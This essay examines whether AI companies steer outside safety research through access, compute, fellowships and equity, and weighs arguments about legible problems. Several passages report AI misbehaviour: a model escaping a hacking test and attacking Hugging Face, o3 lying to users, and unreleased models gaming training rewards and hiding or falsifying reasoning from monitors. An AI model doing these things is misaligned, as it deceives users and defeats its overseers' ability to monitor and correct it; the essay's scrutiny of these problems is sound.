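Outside researchers who want a lab to use their results often need something from the lab first, such as access to a model, computing power or a mentor, and many also hope for a job there. These ties could lead to agenda capture, in which the companies a field studies or depends on shape its research questions to suit themselves. Plenty of evidence shows that safety researchers depend on labs, but much less shows that this has changed what they study.

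### Access and compute

Auditors are especially dependent on access to the companies. In *Pick Your Poison*, an August 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, host Nathan Labenz says leaders of auditing groups have often told him that their biggest concern was staying on good terms with the companies so the companies would invite them back. At the time, METR and Redwood Research were going into OpenAI to investigate how one of its models had escaped from a hacking test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Labenz suggests that six to ten auditing groups could bargain with the companies together.

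His guest, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, worries less. He thinks METR is now so well known that shutting it out would cause a lab more trouble than a harsh report would. He also thinks a flattering evaluation wouldn't fool people for long. OpenAI's o3 lied so often that ordinary users would have noticed within two days, whatever the evaluators had written. This second argument is good for flaws that users run into, but it is weaker for rare failures and for models that hide what they are doing, and it doesn't apply to models a lab never releases. Smaller auditors also lack the protection METR gets from being well known.

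Labenz's account is secondhand, and it concerns what auditors feel free to say, not what they choose to study. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues more broadly that evaluations became the safety community's flagship project and ended up helping AI companies. Even if that is right, the companies may not have steered anyone toward evaluations.

Companies have also given auditors computing power. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* reports that METR once acknowledged on its homepage both non-public access and compute credits. In at least one case, the resources an experiment required changed the question outsiders were answering. When OpenAI launched its open-weight gpt-oss models, it fine-tuned them to estimate how much harm a malicious user could do with them. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* explains that because this took a lot of resources,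 the company asked outside assessors to review its methods and results instead of doing similar work themselves. The assessors could criticize OpenAI's experiment, but a review can't catch everything a second experiment would.

### Jobs, funding and equity

The Anthropic Fellows Program combines several of these ties. A fellow in the 2026 cohorts gets $3,850 a week and about $15,000 a month for compute, or roughly $125,000 over four months. In return, the fellow works on a project "aligned with our research priorities", with Perez as a possible mentor. Anthropic reports that earlier fellows produced papers at a high rate and that over 40% received a full-time offer, but it doesn't say how many accepted.

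Anthropic sets the general topics for its fellows' research, as an employer normally would, but the range is broad and includes AI welfare, which has no obvious commercial use. People outside the company can also check and build on the papers, since fellows rarely use its private systems. To find out whether the program changes what fellows study, one could ask them on arrival what they would study with the same money and no mentor, then compare their answers with what they publish. The program may have a larger effect on people who haven't applied yet. Four in ten fellows get a job offer, so anyone who wants to work at a lab has a reason to pick topics that labs hire for.

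Much of the field's money comes from outside the labs. Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million to AI-related groups since January 2024, according to Transformer. But many potential donors got rich from AI companies. *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now* (Perez et al., 2025) estimated that the AI safety community was worth tens of billions of dollars but was spending only hundreds of millions a year on AI safety. Apart from the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient's main donor, most of this wealth appeared to be in Anthropic and other AI companies.

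They advised that shareholders who planned to donate should sell and give away most of that money soon. An organization that gets money early can grow sooner, while later gifts will compete with everyone else's. They also thought the community depended too heavily on a few companies. Their advice was the same even if lab shares kept rising much faster than the market.

The post is about when to give, but parts of it are evidence against simple capture by the labs. It singles out efforts to influence US policy as underfunded, at about $10 million a year, when figures in the AI industry had just announced more than $100 million to oppose regulation. So an Anthropic research lead was urging shareholders to fund lobbying that their own companies might not like. Commenters worried more about who would choose the recipients. One suspected that people with a lot of lab equity undervalue "technical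 philosophy", and half hoped they would wait to give. Another pointed out that early donors get to decide which organizations have a voice.

The sums are now far larger. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offering price, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring. Much of the money may go to causes such as global health, but 1% of the founders' pledge would exceed what Perez and his co-authors thought the whole AI safety field spent in a year. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) notes that the size of these gifts depends on the share price. A safety group that depends on them would therefore benefit when Anthropic does well, even if no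 donor asked it for anything.

Equity can also make it expensive to speak out. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that AI could end humanity. He told Axios that he left after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). He said he no longer had anything to gain from the company's valuation. But his case gives little evidence of whether colleagues who keep their shares choose different research.

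### Evidence that research questions changed

The most direct testimony comes from a former OpenAI employee, who told Transformer anonymously that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers for anything unflattering. The employee said this shaped "what projects people are even willing to take on", because few people want to spend months on work they can't publish. This is evidence that the reviews changed which questions researchers studied, though it comes from one person at one company.

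One lab's preferences may well have spread to outside researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network computes its answers. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, attributes the surge of interest in it to Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Two academics, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, wrote in 2024 that the demand for advisors had drawn some language researchers into the topic. But people also study interpretability because they find it interesting, and Google DeepMind has pulled back from some of its own work on it, so the labs don't all push research in the same direction.

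The best data come from Strauss, Moure and colleagues' *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025). They collected generative AI papers published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They used a language model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sort them into eight topics. They also searched the titles and abstracts of all the papers for words linked to high-risk uses, such as "hospital" or "disinformation". They divided credit for joint papers according to each institution's share of the authors.

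| Papers, adjusted for shared authorship | Universities | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| All generative AI | 3,578 | 1,527 |
| Medical settings | 53 | 9 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 |
| Persuasion, sycophancy, addiction, reward hacking | 16 | 6 |
| Hallucinations and other errors | 28 | 24 |

High-risk areas accounted for 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. Companies concentrated on alignment and on testing, most of it before release. Relative to their output, they did twice as much work as universities on hallucinations and other errors, as one would expect if commercial interest guided them, since customers complain about wrong answers. But the universities' 6% is also low, so corporate incentives can't explain most of the neglect of these areas. Companies also devoted a larger share of their papers to safety and reliability, 16% compared with 12% for universities.

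Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial pressure and a philosophy centered on existential risk, but they don't test either explanation. Companies and universities also hire different people, who might have chosen different topics anyway. Keyword searches miss papers that use other words, and a count of six company papers in five years on sycophancy, persuasion and reward hacking looks too low. The published totals are also confusing, because the two groups' generative AI papers add up to 8,261 and reach the stated 9,439 only if one adds the safety papers. Most importantly, the data cover only what companies publish, so a lab that privately studied misuse of its live systems would appear to have ignored the problem.

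Strauss and colleagues describe the neglect of harms already happening to users. Many people in AI safety worry instead that research useful to labs crowds out work on problems that will matter most when AI is much more powerful.

### Problems that leaders don't recognize

Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk, gives the most direct argument against choosing projects by whether labs will adopt the results. Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) calls a problem "legible" if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they probably won't deploy a system, or allow others to, until it is solved. They may go ahead despite an "illegible" problem because it is obscure or easy to overlook. Solving a legible problem removes a reason to wait, so deployment comes sooner and leaves less time to work on the illegible ones. Dai therefore thinks such work has low or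 even negative value for reducing existential risk.

Suppose the legible problems will take four years to solve and the illegible ones six, and a lab deploys a very powerful system as soon as the legible ones look solved. The illegible problems then remain open for two years after deployment. If extra researchers solve the legible problems a year sooner, this dangerous period grows to three years. But if the lab is going to deploy in year three regardless, the extra work removes a danger without changing the deployment date.

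So a lot depends on whether leaders wait. One commenter doubted that they do, pointing out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok caused a scandal by calling itself "MechaHitler". Anthropic's record gives Dai more support, since its scaling policy led it to put the constitutional classifiers in place when it released Claude Opus 4. If a researcher favors a project because a lab needs the result before a release, Dai's argument applies fully to that project.

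Dai would rather researchers made illegible problems legible, which is "almost as good" as solving them. The examples in *Problems I've tried to legibilize* include the human tendency to neglect risks while trying to do good, and the need for AI systems to be competent at philosophy before people rely on them for safety research. A lab can't easily adopt a solution to either. One commenter on that post says alignment work at labs is "almost by definition" work on legible problems, except when people there are trying to make other problems legible to their colleagues.

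Some of Perez's work is an exception of this kind. The sleeper agents paper turned an abstract worry into an experiment that executives and officials could understand. That paper and his interest in demonstrations for policymakers suggest that his practice fits Dai's advice better than a strict adoption standard would.

Dai also considers a reply from Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop RLHF. Christiano argues that solving an obscure problem can require solving a familiar one first, so learning to align today's models may build the skills needed to align much stronger ones. Dai questions how strong that dependence is and asks whether there are even less legible problems to aim for. One commenter goes further than Dai and argues that progress on legible problems often makes the illegible ones worse, citing RLHF as the main example. Another suspects that many illegible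 problems are obscure because they aren't important, in which case Dai's advice would waste scarce talent.

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, made a related criticism in December 2024. He argued that researchers work where progress is easy and avoid the problems that will decide whether humanity survives, like a drunk who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because that is where the light is. Perez's method is clearly open to this criticism, because a preference for experiments that finish overnight favors the problems they can address.

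The main defense of working on present-day problems is that they give feedback. Researchers find out within days if an idea about jailbreaks is wrong, but they may never find out if an idea about superintelligence is. Experiments also turn up problems nobody was looking for, such as emergent misalignment. Some fixes carry over to stronger models, as inoculation prompting did from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. That is encouraging for the next model or two, but weak evidence that fixes will work on a system that can outwit the people testing it. Wentworth's criticism is most convincing for problems that won't appear until such a system exists.

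### When only cautious labs adopt

Uneven adoption could also backfire. If researchers keep showing that labs need more safeguards but no law requires them, only cautious labs will add them, and those labs will then develop new models more slowly. Investors will prefer the reckless labs, whose better models will also help build the next generation, and eventually the most reckless lab will lead.

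The strength of this argument depends on how much the safeguards burden a lab. Anthropic's newest classifiers add so little computation that no lab would lose its lead by using them. Google uses similar probes, which shows that methods needing little computation do spread beyond one cautious company. A test that forces a lab to retrain a model or delay a release is a much greater burden, and the argument is strong for such measures unless a rule binds every lab.

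The evidence on whether the market rewards safety is mixed. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic has done well partly because customers want reliability. But he also says that people kept using o3 despite its lying because it was the best reasoning model available, and concludes that customers care more about capability. Anthropic's valuation at least shows that a company can install costly safeguards and still attract investors, though not what would happen if safety required a year's delay.

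### Carlsmith's move to Anthropic

Dai worked out the argument about legible problems after feeling uneasy that Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic. Carlsmith, a philosopher, had spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy studying AI risk. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he explains that he will help write the document that sets out how Claude should behave, and he takes the objections to working at a lab more seriously than most people who accept such jobs.

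He first considers the objection that his project, writing better instructions, won't help much because most of the existential risk from misalignment comes from systems that disobey their instructions. He gives this some weight but thinks the work could matter in ways that are hard to foresee, and that he is unusually well suited to it. He also wants to test his more abstract ideas in practice, working with the people most likely to implement them. He argues that labs can do some things outsiders can't, such as credibly sharing evidence of danger from their own models.

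Carlsmith accepts that Anthropic may already employ too many of the field's safety researchers, which could lead to groupthink and make people reluctant to criticize the company. He negotiated the right to publish without approval, except when writing about his work there, but still expects informal pressure. He also plans to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave or see his shares lose their value. A commenter on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* asked why he would take equity at all, since someone who evaluates Claude's character shouldn't lose a fortune by concluding that further training is unsafe. The commenter has a point, because refusing the shares would remove a conflict of interest that his financial planning only reduces.

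Carlsmith still says that no company, Anthropic included, has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that a wiser world wouldn't let any of them try. He gives a double-digit percentage chance that this technology destroys humanity's future. So a lab will hire someone who says such things in public. But he wrote the post before he started the job, and he had formed his views elsewhere. A better test would be what he and others like him write after several years at a lab.

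### Doubts about the strongest models

By November 2026, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models, according to more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). The models were difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests. They had become better at gaming the rewards used in training, and some hid their reasoning from the people monitoring them or wrote a misleading version of it. Some insiders think researchers can fix this, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

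The sources are anonymous, and nobody knows what share of the staff they speak for. But Anthropic's alignment lead had written publicly in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe".

The report doesn't evaluate any particular method. Constitutional classifiers stop people from misusing a model, so they could work perfectly on a model that its developers can't control. Inoculation prompting and the monitoring of written reasoning are more relevant to controlling the model itself. Staff at both labs have such methods, and many still don't think they are enough. One researcher told Mills that once models are smarter than people, many existing schemes "sort of go out the window". This counts against the hope that today's fixes will carry over to those models, although the models might be even harder to control without the fixes.

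Dai assumes that leaders wait when they can see a problem. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security and might hold back again, and OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases. Yet some employees fear that executives will put profit first. There is also debate about keeping future models for internal use only, which Anthropic's spokesperson said "doesn't make it safe". If labs do this, safeguards on customer traffic will cover less of the risk, and researchers will have more reason to work on monitoring and restricting models inside the company.
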